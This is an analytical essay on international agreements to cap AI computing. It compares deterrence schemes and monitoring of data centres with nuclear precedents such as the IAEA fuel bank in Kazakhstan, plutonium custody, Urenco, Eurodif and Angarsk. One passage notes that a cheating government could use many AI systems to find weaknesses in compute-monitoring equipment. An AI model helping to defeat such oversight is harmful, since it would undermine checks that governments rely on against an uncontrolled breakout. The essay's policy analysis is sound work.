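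The critic suspects that the gap exists because any rule that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither would let other countries cast the deciding vote. The MIRI draft partly supports this, since either power can block its council. A formal procedure would still help in the many disputes where both sides wanted a settlement. Kokotajlo's reply shows that a loose deal might be better than no deal, but a government deciding whether to sign would also want to know how often it would face a crisis.

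### Knowing that a breakout has begun

Nuclear deterrence benefits from a fairly clear signal, because radar can detect missiles in flight and each side knows that the other's radar works. The same critic asks how well deterrence would work if the only evidence of a launch were the opinion of a panel of experts notorious for disagreeing. He thinks this is the position with AI, where people may dispute whether a new method is dangerous even after they have seen it. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) makes a similar objection to MAIM, arguing that the proposal underestimates the difficulty.

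Plan A tries to provide a signal through what Kokotajlo calls total research transparency. Data centres that train AI would publish logs of their activity in real time for rival companies, foreign governments and academics to read, while those serving customers would stay private. Kokotajlo prefers this to visits by government auditors, who might come only once a month or accept a dangerous project as harmless safety research. A competitor would have the expertise to notice the danger and a commercial reason to report it.

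Everyone would then know at once if a data centre stopped publishing its logs or its owner expelled the inspectors, and governments could agree in advance to treat such acts as the start of a breakout. The logs would not settle a case like the one in 2031, in which everyone can see the research but disagrees about what it will lead to. They also would not help if the owner falsified them. Forethought warns that a cheating government might use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment, and proposes that all AI systems should refuse such work.

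An unclear signal is more dangerous when the sites are easy to destroy. Friedman expects such sites to invite pre-emption, sabotage or hasty destruction in a false alarm, and contrasts them with nuclear forces that can survive a first strike. The contrast is not exact, because the United States could lose its data centres in Mongolia and still have the forces to retaliate against Chinese ones in Canada. But a government planning a breakout would have good reason to attack first. In the strategy Davidson describes, it prepares to destroy its rival's data centres the moment the rival detects the cheating, and tries to keep its own for as long as possible.

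### Using the threat for other purposes

Once both countries could destroy each other's chips, either could do so in a dispute unrelated to AI. In *Is it Actually a Deal?*, the critic imagines Chinese leaders worrying that an unstable American president might destroy their chips for no good reason. He thinks both governments would weigh this definite danger against the vaguer one of an AI takeover, and might decide not to sign.

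Kokotajlo wants retaliation to seriously harm the country that carries it out, because he relies on that harm to prevent frivolous use. But in the table above, the same harm discourages China from acting, which makes the threat less credible when it is needed. Some level of harm might serve both purposes, but it would be hard to maintain because the economy would depend more on AI every year.

A war that began for other reasons could also lead to the destruction of most of the world's AI capacity, even if nobody had attempted a breakout. Kokotajlo gives the example of a war over Taiwan, in which the two countries stop sharing information about their AI projects, each begins to fear that the other is racing, and they probably destroy the chips.

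The loss from destroying the chips protects against misuse only if it falls on both sides. The critic supposes that China's economy comes to depend less on AI chips than America's does. China might then gain an advantage by destroying everyone's chips, and an American politician who foresaw this would oppose the deal. Kokotajlo's argument about the loss does not answer this objection, because the government that triggered the destruction would have relatively little to lose.

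The chips in cold storage would give the United States an advantage of its own. According to Forethought, the scenario has the United States holding 35 per cent of the world's computing power in 2040 and China 20 per cent. After mutual destruction only the stored chips would remain, and the United States would have 80 per cent of those and China 8. The United States would go from having less than twice as much computing power as China to having ten times as much. Both countries might therefore be tempted to trigger the destruction, China because it depended less on AI and the United States because it would have more left afterwards. Negotiators could reduce the American temptation by changing the size of each country's reserve, but Washington would be less likely to accept an arrangement that gave China more.

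### Vulnerable and protected sites

Plan A depends on data centres that are easy to destroy. Strong defences, or a host determined to keep every foreign army out, would weaken the threat that is supposed to keep the parties to the deal. An international custodian, by contrast, would hold the chips for all the parties, so it would want a well-defended building and a host that promised to let nobody in, including the state that supplied the chips.

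Mongolia would be a poor host for a custodian that must keep chips safe from China, because Chinese troops could reach it quickly. Kill switches could partly reconcile secure custody with a rival's ability to stop the chips, since the rival could disable them without entering a well-guarded building. But an outside government could then switch off the custodian's chips at any time, so the custodian could keep its promise of access to the other members only with that government's consent.

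## The case for an international custodian, on the model of the uranium bank in Kazakhstan

The model for an international custodian of AI chips is a store of reactor fuel in north-eastern Kazakhstan. The IAEA keeps 90 tonnes of its own low-enriched uranium (LEU) there, at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, and can sell this uranium to a country whose usual supplier has cut it off. LEU can fuel power reactors but can't be used in a bomb unless someone enriches it further. Kazakhstan operates and guards the store, and has promised by treaty not to interfere with the uranium.

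If an international custodian held chips the way the fuel bank in Kazakhstan holds uranium, a government that wanted its chips back for a prohibited training run would have to ask the custodian or take them by force on another state's soil. The host state would not own the chips but would have a duty to protect them. Customers would depend on an official applying published rules rather than on a rival government. How far the fuel bank supports this case depends on what its agreements provide and how closely chips resemble uranium.

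### How the bank was built

The first money came from a non-profit organisation, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). In 2006, with the backing of the investor Warren Buffett, it pledged $50 million on condition that others gave $100 million. According to NTI's *IAEA Board Approves Agreement for Hosting the IAEA’s LEU Fuel Bank*, the United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan had met that condition by 2009. NTI hoped to slow the spread of enrichment plants, which can make material for bombs as well as fuel for reactors. Countries have less reason to build these plants if they are sure they can buy fuel.

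The IAEA's Board of Governors authorised the bank on 3 December 2010, and Kazakhstan offered to host it in July 2011. After four years of negotiation, the Board approved a host-state agreement in June 2015, along with an agreement that lets the uranium cross Russia. The IAEA and Kazakhstan signed the host-state agreement that August. According to the IAEA, the legal framework also includes a technical agreement with Kazakhstan and a contract with the Ulba plant.

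Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA needed a transit agreement with China as well. Two deliveries filled the store, according to Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*. The first, 32 cylinders from the French company Orano, arrived in October 2019 after travelling for more than four weeks by truck to a French port, by ship to Russia and by train to Kazakhstan. In December the Kazakh state company Kazatomprom delivered another 28 cylinders of Kazakh uranium enriched at a Russian plant.

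The donors' $150 million was meant to cover set-up and running costs until 2036. Kazakhstan pays for the building's electricity, heating and staff, and charges the IAEA one euro a year for storage. The bank took nine years from the Board's decision to the last delivery. Most AI chips remain in use for less time than that, so a custodian for chips would have to be ready much sooner.

### How a country would draw on the reserve

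Suppose that a country has one large reactor and its supplier stops deliveries for political reasons. The Arms Control Association (2015) lists four conditions for buying from the bank:

1. The supply of LEU to a nuclear power plant has been disrupted.
2. The country cannot get LEU on the market, from another government or by any other means.
3. It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which opens all its nuclear material to IAEA inspection, and is complying with it.
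4. It has signed a supply agreement with the IAEA and paid the full cost of replacing what it takes.

The IAEA's Director General decides whether a country qualifies, using criteria fixed in advance. NTI describes the Director General as a neutral third party but acknowledges that governments the IAEA has criticised, such as Iran's, may disagree.

Delivery would be slow. The IAEA has to give Kazakhstan a list of the goods at least 90 days before exporting them, and details of the route at least 30 days before. If the journey took as long as the one from France, the uranium would arrive about four months after the IAEA sent the list. A factory would then have to make it into fuel. The IAEA would use the recipient country's payment to buy new stock, presumably by inviting bids as it did the first time.

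The full reserve is enough for one complete load of fuel for a 1,000-megawatt reactor, or for three of the partial reloads that keep one running. The world has about 440 power reactors, so the reserve might already be empty when a second country needs it.

Nobody had yet drawn on the bank when the Ulba plant reported on its use, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The release procedure is therefore untested. The bank could still be succeeding, because the IAEA's secretariat described it in 2010 as "designed to be used rarely", and its existence may discourage suppliers from cutting anyone off. But the ordinary market also works well. *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), a report by an IAEA expert group, describes a Finnish power plant that had bought uranium from seven countries and enrichment from three companies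 within two years. It is therefore hard to tell whether the bank has changed any country's plans.

The bank also places few conditions on its customers. Some early proposals would have required them to give up enrichment, and the Arms Control Association's *Kazakhstan Approved as Fuel Bank Site* (2015) reports that many developing countries objected. The IAEA dropped the idea, so a customer may buy from the bank and still build its own enrichment plant. Yudin concludes in *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2011) that supply guarantees cannot reduce the risk from new or existing enrichment plants. A chip custodian meant to enforce a compute cap would have to impose stricter conditions.

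### What protects the uranium from its host

The host-state agreement contains detailed rules meant to stop a government from taking something valuable on its own territory. Its French text, in the IAEA's circular INFCIRC/916 (2017), puts the uranium under the IAEA's control and in its legal possession. Kazakhstan may not search, requisition, confiscate or expropriate the uranium, whether by a court order, an official's decision or a new law. Kazakh courts have no jurisdiction over the IAEA's property unless the IAEA waives its immunity, and a waiver cannot extend to enforcement.

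Nobody may enter the store without the Director General's consent, except Kazakh regulators carrying out inspections, plant staff doing the work in their contract, and Kazakhstan responding to an emergency, or the threat of one, that requires immediate measures. The operator must record each of these visits and report it to the IAEA as soon as possible. IAEA staff may enter at any time, subject to safety and security rules, and may fit their own locks and seals. Kazakhstan may send an escort with them.

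Several clauses guard against Kazakhstan blocking access to the uranium. Kazakhstan may not obstruct the uranium's movement, and its export bans do not cover the material. If electricity or another service fails, the authorities must give the IAEA's needs the same priority as those of essential government bodies.

Kazakhstan, however, is responsible for physical security. The IAEA may install equipment to check that the store is protected against theft, sabotage and seizure by force, but Kazakh police guard the outside, and Kazakhstan is the state best placed to take the uranium.

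If Kazakhstan seized the uranium, the IAEA could go to arbitration. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. If either step takes more than six months, the President of the International Court of Justice makes the appointment, so an uncooperative host could delay the first hearing by about a year. That may be tolerable for uranium, but in a year a seized site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly 3,000 times the limit in the MIRI draft.

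The agreement lasts ten years and renews automatically unless one side gives a year's notice. The first term ends in January 2027, so any notice was due by January 2026. Either side can also end the agreement a year after notifying the other of a serious breach. The uranium would then leave the country. Kazakhstan would pay for the removal if it had committed the breach, and otherwise the IAEA would pay.

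Kazakhstan has had little reason to break these promises. It is the world's largest producer of natural uranium, and it gave up the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union. In *Remarks at Signing of the Host State Agreement*, the IAEA's Director General, Yukiya Amano, cited both facts as reasons to trust the country. Its record suggests that a carefully chosen host will respect a treaty when it would gain very little by breaking it. A host with a large stock of AI chips would be much more tempted to break its treaty.

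### The plan to take custody of plutonium

The IAEA once considered holding its members' plutonium, a more dangerous material than the uranium in the Kazakhstan bank. Reactors produce plutonium as they run, and reprocessing plants can separate it from the used fuel for use in new fuel or a bomb. The IAEA's *International Plutonium Management*, published in 1977, warned that national stockpiles would let a state acquire nuclear explosives quickly. Inspectors could account for the plutonium, but they could not stop a state from accumulating it. Inspectors at a declared data centre would be in much the same position with AI chips.

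Article XII.A.5 of the IAEA's Statute, negotiated in the 1950s, allows the agency to require members to deposit with it any plutonium or similar material beyond what they need for specified peaceful uses. The IAEA must return the material "promptly" when its owner requests it for such a use. The IAEA must also spread its stores geographically so that no country or region holds too much.

In December 1978 the IAEA's Director General brought together experts to turn this provision into a working scheme. They spent three years developing a single plan. Then, in early 1982, a group of developing countries proposed a looser one, and three other countries responded with a stricter one (de Montmollin, *Proposed Alternatives for International Plutonium Storage*, 1983). The experts sent all three plans to the Board without recommending any.

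| Plan | Who decides what is surplus | How the owner gets plutonium back |
|---|---|---|
| Original (Alternative A) | The owner, who must declare a use for the rest | Promptly, once the IAEA is satisfied that the declared use is peaceful, under safeguards and not stockpiling |
| Looser (Alternative B) | The owner | Promptly on request, after giving the quantity, timing and place of use |
| Stricter (Alternative C) | The owner, but the IAEA can question the declared use | Only after the IAEA has assessed the declared use; an advisory body can consider disputes |

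The plans differed mainly over how much say the custodian should have when an owner wanted its property back. The 2005 expert group concluded that this and several similar initiatives of the period had failed mainly because governments could not agree on what commitments a state must make to take part. Some countries also planned to use plutonium as fuel and worried about interruptions to their supply, while others had no such plans. Then the growth of nuclear power slowed in much of the developed world, and the problem seemed less urgent.

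Such a slowdown looks unlikely for AI chips, so governments might feel more pressure to agree. They would also have more to lose, because a custodian enforcing a compute cap would have to interfere with national AI programmes. The plutonium experts concluded that a scheme would be generally acceptable only if it did not interfere with national energy programmes.

Even if governments had agreed, most of the plutonium would not have moved far. The experts thought it impracticable for the IAEA to build its own stores, and proposed using existing reprocessing and fuel plants. The minister John Moore said in a written answer of March 1982 (UK Parliament, *plutonium storage*) that the British government, which took part in the talks, did not expect to store plutonium from reprocessing elsewhere. Plutonium from a British plant could have been under IAEA custody in Britain, where British forces could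 still have taken it. A similar arrangement for chips would keep them on national soil under a stronger inspector.

### Differences between chips and fuel

The comparison from here on, including the design of a chip bank, is the author's own analysis.

The fuel bank insures buyers against a cut in supply. It was not designed to stop a state from reclaiming its own stock, since the IAEA bought the uranium from two companies with donors' money, and neither the companies nor the donors have a right to take it back. In a breakout by the owner's government, that government might try to reclaim chips it regards as its own. The plutonium scheme had to deal with this problem and the fuel bank does not, so the bank's success is weak evidence that custody of chips would work.

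Uranium in a sealed cylinder remains usable for decades, although the IAEA has to recertify the cylinders for transport at set intervals. AI chips lose most of their commercial value within a few years as better ones appear, but they would stay valuable for longer if an agreement limited the production of new chips. They could also become more dangerous in storage as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a chip stored for five years could do work that would have required about 243 identical chips when it entered storage.

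A reactor uses up its fuel, so if the IAEA sold uranium to the wrong country, the loss would be limited to one shipment. A chip can complete one training run and start another the next day, so the custodian would have to recover any chip it released. That would be difficult if the borrower had just broken the agreement.

An international custodian could let customers use AI chips without releasing any of them. This is the main advantage chips have over nuclear fuel as an object of custody, since the IAEA cannot supply a reactor without handing over uranium. A data centre can sell computation to users who never touch its machines, so the custodian could serve a customer in another country, check that the job was lawful and stop it if it was not.

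However, stolen chips are easier to misuse than stolen low-enriched uranium. Kazakhstan would need to enrich the uranium at Ulba further to make a bomb, and Kazatomprom had to use a Russian plant even to make reactor fuel. A working data centre could be used without any comparable step, and a host that lacked the engineers to run it could hire them or invite another government in.

### The design of a chip bank

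A small chip bank could copy the fuel bank closely. It would serve countries cut off from AI computing for political reasons. They would have to show that no other supplier would serve them, accept inspection of their own clusters and pay for what they used. The head of the custodian would decide which countries met these criteria and assign them computing time. Demand might be greater than for uranium, because five American companies hold most of the world's AI computing power, whereas a reactor operator can choose among suppliers in several countries.

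The fuel bank holds about enough fuel for one of the world's 440 reactors. The same share of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 would be about 36,000. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each, they would cost about $1.1 billion, more than seven times what donors gave for the fuel bank. They could perform 10^24 FLOP in under eight hours and 10^26 in about 32 days. A reserve this small would still be very valuable to whoever seized it, but it would leave more than 99 per cent of the world's chips in national hands.

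To reduce the risk of breakout, the custodian would need to hold a large share of the chips. Buying all 16 million H100-equivalents at the same price would cost about $500 billion. Companies would therefore have to deposit most of the chips while keeping title to them, and the custodian would need a rule for returning them.

The three plutonium plans differ in how much power the custodian would have to refuse a withdrawal. If it had to return chips on request, as in the looser plan, the United States could reclaim its chips and then break the cap. Custody would still provide a public warning and a delay while the chips were packed, shipped and installed. A notice period could lengthen that delay. If the custodian could assess the intended use and refuse, as in the stricter plan, custody would offer real protection, but owners would be much less willing to deposit anything. The original plan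 is a compromise on paper, but in a crisis it would depend on whether the custodian said it was satisfied with the owner's declaration, and the owner would press it hard to do so.

Because chips have a short commercial life, the custodian could avoid part of this problem by promising a departing owner money instead of hardware, at a price that fell each year as the chips aged. After about five years the original deposits would be worth little. If the custodian bought all replacements directly from the factories, it would gradually come to own most of the stock without confiscating anything. Replacing a fifth of 16 million H100-equivalents each year would cost about $100 billion at the 2025 price, so user fees would have to pay for it. The custodian would then be running one of the largest businesses in the world, which the IAEA has never had to do.

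Cash would satisfy a company more easily than a government that wanted the chips for their military or strategic value. Such a government would also see that it was giving up its position permanently. Yudin found that no country with enrichment or reprocessing technology was inclined even to seriously discuss putting its national plants under multilateral control. He warned that keeping these plants under national control made it harder to persuade other states not to build their own. A custodian that held only weaker countries' chips would face the same objection.

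The host-state agreement would need changes too. The emergency clause at Ulba lets Kazakhstan enter without permission and does not specify who decides what counts as an emergency. A few hours of unsupervised access to chips could be enough to start a prohibited run, so the custodian would want its own staff present and a way to stop the machines remotely. Arbitration would have to begin within days. The IAEA's rule about spreading its stores would also be worth copying, because a host that seized 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 116 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, while a host that seized 100,000 would need only 11.6 days.

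### A powered-down reserve or a running data centre

A fuel bank keeps its stock idle, and a chip bank could do the same. It would store the chips without power in sealed rooms and keep the networking equipment in another country. Alternatively, the custodian could supervise a working data centre that serves customers. The table compares the two options for 100,000 H100-equivalents. It assumes that the chips lose their value evenly over five years, that electricity costs $70 per megawatt-hour, and that a site rated at 100 megawatts draws 70 megawatts on average.

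| | Powered-down reserve | Running data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the chips | $3.1 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Loss of value each year | $620 million | $620 million |
| Electricity each year | Close to zero | $43 million |
| Lawful use | None until release | Continuous |
| What inspectors must check | Seals, cameras and any sign of power use | Every large job |
| Time to 10^26 FLOP after seizure | Time to install and test the chips, plus 11.6 days | 11.6 days if the hardware, code and staff are ready |

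Turning the chips off saves little money, because most of the expense is the hardware, which loses value whether or not it is running. An idle reserve would also be poor insurance, because a country that had lost access to AI services would have to wait while engineers installed and tested the machines. A running centre could provide computing time the same day.

The idle reserve is better at slowing a breakout. If it took three months to install the chips, a thief would need about 102 days to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, rather than 12 days. A government that planned the theft could shorten this by preparing a building, a power supply and networking equipment in advance. The reserve would also be easier to inspect, since any heat or power use would be suspicious. At a running centre, inspectors would have to tell a prohibited job from thousands of lawful ones, and the staff who kept the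 machines working would have the skills to misuse them.

Chips in daily use could stay in operating data centres, while the custodian kept surplus chips powered down. Plan A's cold storage is a reserve of this kind. An international custodian would be poorly suited to holding it, because if the deal collapsed, both governments would want their chips back just when the custodian had most reason to keep them.

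The custodian could also make a running centre harder to misuse by slowing the connections between its chips, as the MIRI draft proposes for national sites, and keeping the faster equipment in a different country. A host that seized the building could run existing models immediately, but it would have to find and install faster equipment before it could train a large new one.

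## The case for joint ownership, from Urenco and Eurodif

A uranium enrichment plant is more like a data centre than the fuel bank in Kazakhstan is, because the fuel bank stores a product, while a plant can do lawful work one month and prohibited work the next. Two groups of states have owned enrichment plants together since the 1970s. In Urenco, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands shared the technology, and each eventually had a plant. In Eurodif, by contrast, France kept the technology and the only plant, while its partners bought shares and a right to part of the output. Joint ownership of AI chips would rely on the same idea, that a government wanting to misuse a site would have to overcome opposition from partners who had paid for it.

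### What an enrichment plant does

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the kind of atom that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need about 3.5 per cent, and bombs usually need about 93. Enrichment raises the proportion by separating these atoms from the slightly heavier uranium-238. In gaseous diffusion, the older method, a plant pumps uranium gas through porous barriers more than a thousand times, which takes a lot of electricity. Newer plants use centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders in which the heavier atoms drift towards the wall.

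Enriching uranium to 3.5 per cent takes six-tenths of the work needed to make it bomb-grade. The IAEA's 2005 expert group estimated that a working plant might need only a few months to make enough material for one weapon, and that the necessary centrifuges would fit in a good-sized conference room.

### Urenco and the Treaty of Almelo

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970, and it took effect on 19 July 1971. All three were already developing centrifuges. Their main motive was commercial, since a small plant for each country's own reactors would have been secure but expensive. An enrichment plant in West Germany was also politically sensitive, so the first German-owned capacity went into a Dutch and German plant at Almelo with an international staff.

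According to Hansard (1969), the record of British parliamentary debates, the governments planned two joint companies, one based in Britain to own and operate the plants and one based in Germany to design and build them. The first plants, at Almelo and at Capenhurst in England, would have a combined annual capacity of 350 tonnes of separative work, the standard measure of enrichment. By 2005 Urenco had a third plant, at Gronau in Germany, and about 17 times that capacity.

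The treaty entitles each government to an equal interest in the companies. A Joint Committee with one representative from each government oversees the companies and makes all its decisions unanimously. Under the official English text, in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1971), the committee must approve the location of major plants and any transfer of the technology or export of enriched uranium outside the three countries. The committee also decides on safeguards and secrecy, and the companies must obey its directives. Managers and shareholders decide whether a project makes commercial sense. The expert group found that this separation of political and commercial decisions had never disrupted production.

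Several clauses protect the partners against being denied supply. The companies must try to meet every order from customers in the three countries. If an order requires a new plant that the companies can't fully finance, the customer's government can cover the shortfall, and the companies must then fill the order. Disputes can go to an arbitration panel. The parties have three months to assemble it, compared with about a year under the agreement for the Kazakh fuel bank. But a partner outside the dispute can block arbitration on security grounds.

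The three countries did not stay equal partners in every plant. Each had already spent heavily on its own centrifuge and did not want to give it up, so in 1974 they agreed to keep separate designs. They also disagreed about when to build new plants and how to sell the output. By the mid-1970s the host country was paying for two-thirds of a new plant, and its share later rose to 90 per cent. Through the late 1970s and the 1980s, Urenco was in effect three national companies, each able to build centrifuges and run a plant without the others.

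A 1993 restructuring made Urenco's partners more dependent on one another by concentrating plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacture in the Netherlands and centrifuge research in Germany. The expert group thought that dividing expertise this way, together with close oversight, could "even make a unilateral breakout extremely difficult".

Since the treaty's first ten years ended, any government has been free to withdraw with a year's notice. By the group's account, a government that left could put a new national company in charge of the plant on its territory, and the plant would keep running, but making new centrifuges and rebuilding a research programme would be hard. Urenco's division of labour therefore makes a captured plant difficult to replace or expand, but does not stop it from running. That difficulty would matter much less to a government that had captured a data centre and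 needed it for only a few weeks.

### A. Q. Khan and the centrifuge designs

The three governments also expected their joint organisation to keep centrifuge technology from spreading, but it failed within five years. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that was a subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 FDO asked him to help translate German documents on an advanced centrifuge, and he spent part of that autumn working at the Almelo site. He had already offered his help to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto.

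Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975, taking centrifuge designs and details of the firms that supplied the parts. Pakistan used both to build an enrichment plant at Kahuta. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence of attempted espionage in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict two years later because the authorities had not served the summons properly. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

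Joint ownership contributed to the leak. Because the partners were sharing their work, German designs were in the Netherlands and needed translating. The Joint Committee could veto an official transfer of technology to Pakistan, but it could not stop an employee from copying documents that way. But poor security at a subcontractor was also to blame, and a purely Dutch programme with the same security could have lost its own designs the same way.

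The expert group acknowledged that international cooperation might increase the risk of partners misusing what they learned. It considered Urenco's model suitable for countries that had already developed the technology themselves, and Eurodif's model better where most partners had not.

The secrets most at risk at a jointly owned data centre would be AI models and the methods for training them. People who operate an AI chip do not learn how to manufacture one, and very few factories could use the design if they did. But a finished model is a computer file, and someone who copied it could run it the same day on suitable hardware, whereas Pakistan needed roughly a decade to turn Khan's designs into weapons-grade uranium. Strict control of chips would leave a thief fewer places to run the model, but running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a small hidden cluster might be enough.

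### Black-box centrifuges

When Urenco's centrifuge technology spread to France and the United States, governments tried to let the new hosts use the machines without learning how to make them. Eurodif's diffusion plant, run by the French company Areva, used too much electricity to compete with centrifuges, so Areva wanted Urenco's technology for a replacement. In November 2003 Areva agreed to buy half of Enrichment Technology Company, the Urenco subsidiary that develops and manufactures centrifuges. France and the three Urenco governments signed the Treaty of Cardiff in 2005. The UK government's text of the treaty records Areva's intention to use the process for purposes other than making weapons-grade uranium.

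Under the resulting black-box arrangement, Enrichment Technology Company builds and installs the centrifuges, and the plant's operator runs them without access to their design. A separate agreement with Washington governs the classified information that passes between Urenco and its American plant.

This arrangement protects better against theft of centrifuge designs, like A. Q. Khan's, than against seizure of the plant. A host that took over a black-box plant could not copy the centrifuges, but it could try to keep them running and change what they produced. AI chips are already black boxes, because buyers cannot reproduce them. Sealing the hardware more tightly would therefore do little to prevent a prohibited training run.

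Sealing the software could give more protection. Partners could send questions to a model and receive its answers, while the model and its training code remained encrypted and inaccessible to the host's engineers. A host that seized the building would then need its own training code and data. This would be a serious obstacle for a host without an advanced AI industry, but the United States or China would have plenty of code and data.

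### Eurodif and its French plant

Eurodif was formed in 1973. By the mid-1970s its members were Belgium, France, Iran, Italy and Spain. Its one plant, in southern France, began operating in 1979. Each country invested in proportion to its share of the output. France managed the plant and kept its porous-barrier technology secret. French law governed the company, which had no equivalent of Urenco's treaty or Joint Committee.

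The Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* quotes a report that gives the shares at one stage. Iran held its interest through Sofidif, a company it owned with France, which increased France's own interest well above its direct holding:

| Country | Direct share | Share through Sofidif | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 28% | 15% | 43% |
| Italy | 25% | None | 25% |
| Belgium | 11% | None | 11% |
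| Spain | 11% | None | 11% |
| Iran | None | 10% | 10% |

The expert group saw advantages in this design. The partners never received the technology, so they could not leak it. The host country already had nuclear weapons, so diversion to a secret weapons programme was hardly a concern. The European partners also received a secure supply of fuel.

Eurodif's other shareholders had to trust French judgement on technical questions. When the company needed to change from diffusion to centrifuges, they could vote on the general decision but could not examine the detailed risks. They also had to keep buying uranium, even when they needed less than expected. Italy had agreed to take 23 per cent of the output, but it built fewer reactors than planned and tried to renegotiate because the contract required it to pay for uranium it could not use. As Italy and Iran changed their positions, the French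 share grew and the company became less multinational.

### Iran's loan and the uranium it never received

According to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, the Shah lent $1 billion to the French Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 to build the Eurodif plant, and in return Iran could buy 10 per cent of the output. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment. The plant opened in 1979, the year of the Islamic revolution. Ayatollah Khomeini initially had no interest in nuclear power, and his government cancelled the agreement and stopped paying. Eurodif never delivered any fuel to Iran.

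Iran then demanded its loan back with interest, while the French companies demanded compensation for the cancelled orders and asked French courts to freeze the loan repayments due to Iran. *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif* (2021) reports a judgment of 21 April 1982 on whether Iran's immunity as a sovereign state protected the money, and *Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others* (2021) covers later proceedings on the same question. In 1984 France's highest civil court ruled that a foreign state could lose this immunity over assets it had committed to the commercial venture in dispute.

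In late 1986 France and Iran moved towards international arbitration under a deal in which France repaid $330 million. Iran's parliament ratified the arbitration agreement on 17 May 1987, according to MEES's *Financial and Banking News* (1987). They reached a final settlement at the end of 1991. Iran received a total of $1.6 billion for the loan and interest, and the French companies received compensation for their losses, partly from an export insurer.

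If that total includes the $330 million, Iran earned about 3 per cent a year on its loan. American consumer prices rose about 6 per cent a year over the same period, so Iran recovered about three-fifths of the loan's original value.

By the time of the settlement Iran wanted the uranium after all, and it asked for delivery under the old contract. France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990. Iran was also under Western sanctions by then. It kept its indirect shareholding, and in April 2007 the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) confirmed that Iran's atomic energy organisation still owned 40 per cent of Sofidif. But under the 1991 agreements the organisation had no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium. France was also withholding its dividends, because a UN Security Council resolution had frozen the organisation's funds.

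Iran cites the episode as proof that it cannot rely on foreign suppliers and must enrich uranium itself. This account omits that Iran cancelled the contract and stopped paying more than a decade before France refused delivery. Nobody can know whether France would have supplied the revolutionary government if it had kept paying.

The later refusal is still a clear case of denial. France had the plant and the technology, its courts could freeze the loan repayments, and Iran had nothing comparable to withhold in return. A small shareholder in a data centre in another country would be in the same position. If cut off, it would also have a reason to build its own cluster, perhaps in secret, which a compute cap is meant to prevent.

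### Russia's enrichment centre at Angarsk

When Arms Control Today reviewed this history, Russia was offering Iran a joint enrichment venture on Russian territory. The offer resembled a wider plan that Vladimir Putin had announced in January 2006. Under that plan, which Loukianova describes in *The International Uranium Enrichment Center at Angarsk*, Russia would set up international centres that sold nuclear fuel services without discrimination while limiting the spread of enrichment technology. Russia and Kazakhstan established the first centre in 2007 at Angarsk, in Siberia.

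Ukraine acquired 10 per cent of the company on 5 October 2010. It paid 2.6 million roubles, then about $85,000, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Ukraine is a full member of the International Uranium Enrichment Center* (2010). Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, kept 80 per cent and Kazakhstan kept 10. World Nuclear News' *Ukraine contract for international enrichment centre* reported that Armenia was also taking a stake.

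Ukraine paid so little because it was not buying part of an enrichment plant. The World Nuclear Association's *Russia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle* explains that the centre has no plants of its own and arranges access to Russia's existing ones. Membership is essentially a supply contract in the form of shares, and such a contract can require very little ownership. In 2020 Kazakhstan's state company sold Russia its half of a separate joint venture, the Uranium Enrichment Centre, for €90 million, except for a single share that preserved its right to buy enrichment.

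Angarsk also has a fuel reserve, which Russia paid for and the IAEA controls. It holds 120 tonnes of LEU, a third more than the store in Kazakhstan, for countries that cannot buy fuel for political reasons. It has been available since 3 February 2011, according to the IAEA's *International Uranium Enrichment Centre*. The reserve does little to reassure a country whose political dispute is with Russia.

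Ukraine became such a country. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Rosatom, Ukraine's largest partner in the Angarsk company, took over the running of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian forces had occupied. On 5 February 2023 President Volodymyr Zelensky imposed 50-year sanctions on 200 Russian nuclear organisations, including Rosatom, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine imposes sanctions against Russia's nuclear industry*. BlackSeaNews' *AO Mezhdunarodnyy Tsentr po Obogashcheniyu Urana (International Uranium Enrichment Centre JSC)* shows that the same decree covered the Angarsk company.

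The company's website still lists Ukraine as a participant. Ukraine's stake became worthless without being confiscated, because a country at war with Russia has no use for a right to buy from Russian plants. The war also showed how little the stake could restrain the majority owner, since Ukraine had no veto over Russian policy and no machinery at Angarsk that it could shut down.

### How the IAEA's experts judged joint plants

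The 2005 expert group sorted multilateral arrangements by how much they changed ownership. Type I leaves ownership unchanged and adds a promise of supply from companies, governments or the IAEA. Type II converts a national plant into a multinational one, and Type III builds a new joint plant. The group cited Urenco and Eurodif as precedents for Type III, and thought a Type II conversion would most likely follow Eurodif's model. For AI, Type I would guarantee access to cloud computing, Type II would convert an American or Chinese data centre to joint ownership, and Type III would build a new joint data centre.

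The group compared each type with a national plant under existing inspections. It did not rank them, because there were too many factors to weigh and a feature that helped prevent the spread of weapons could make supply less secure. It was more definite about the main risks.

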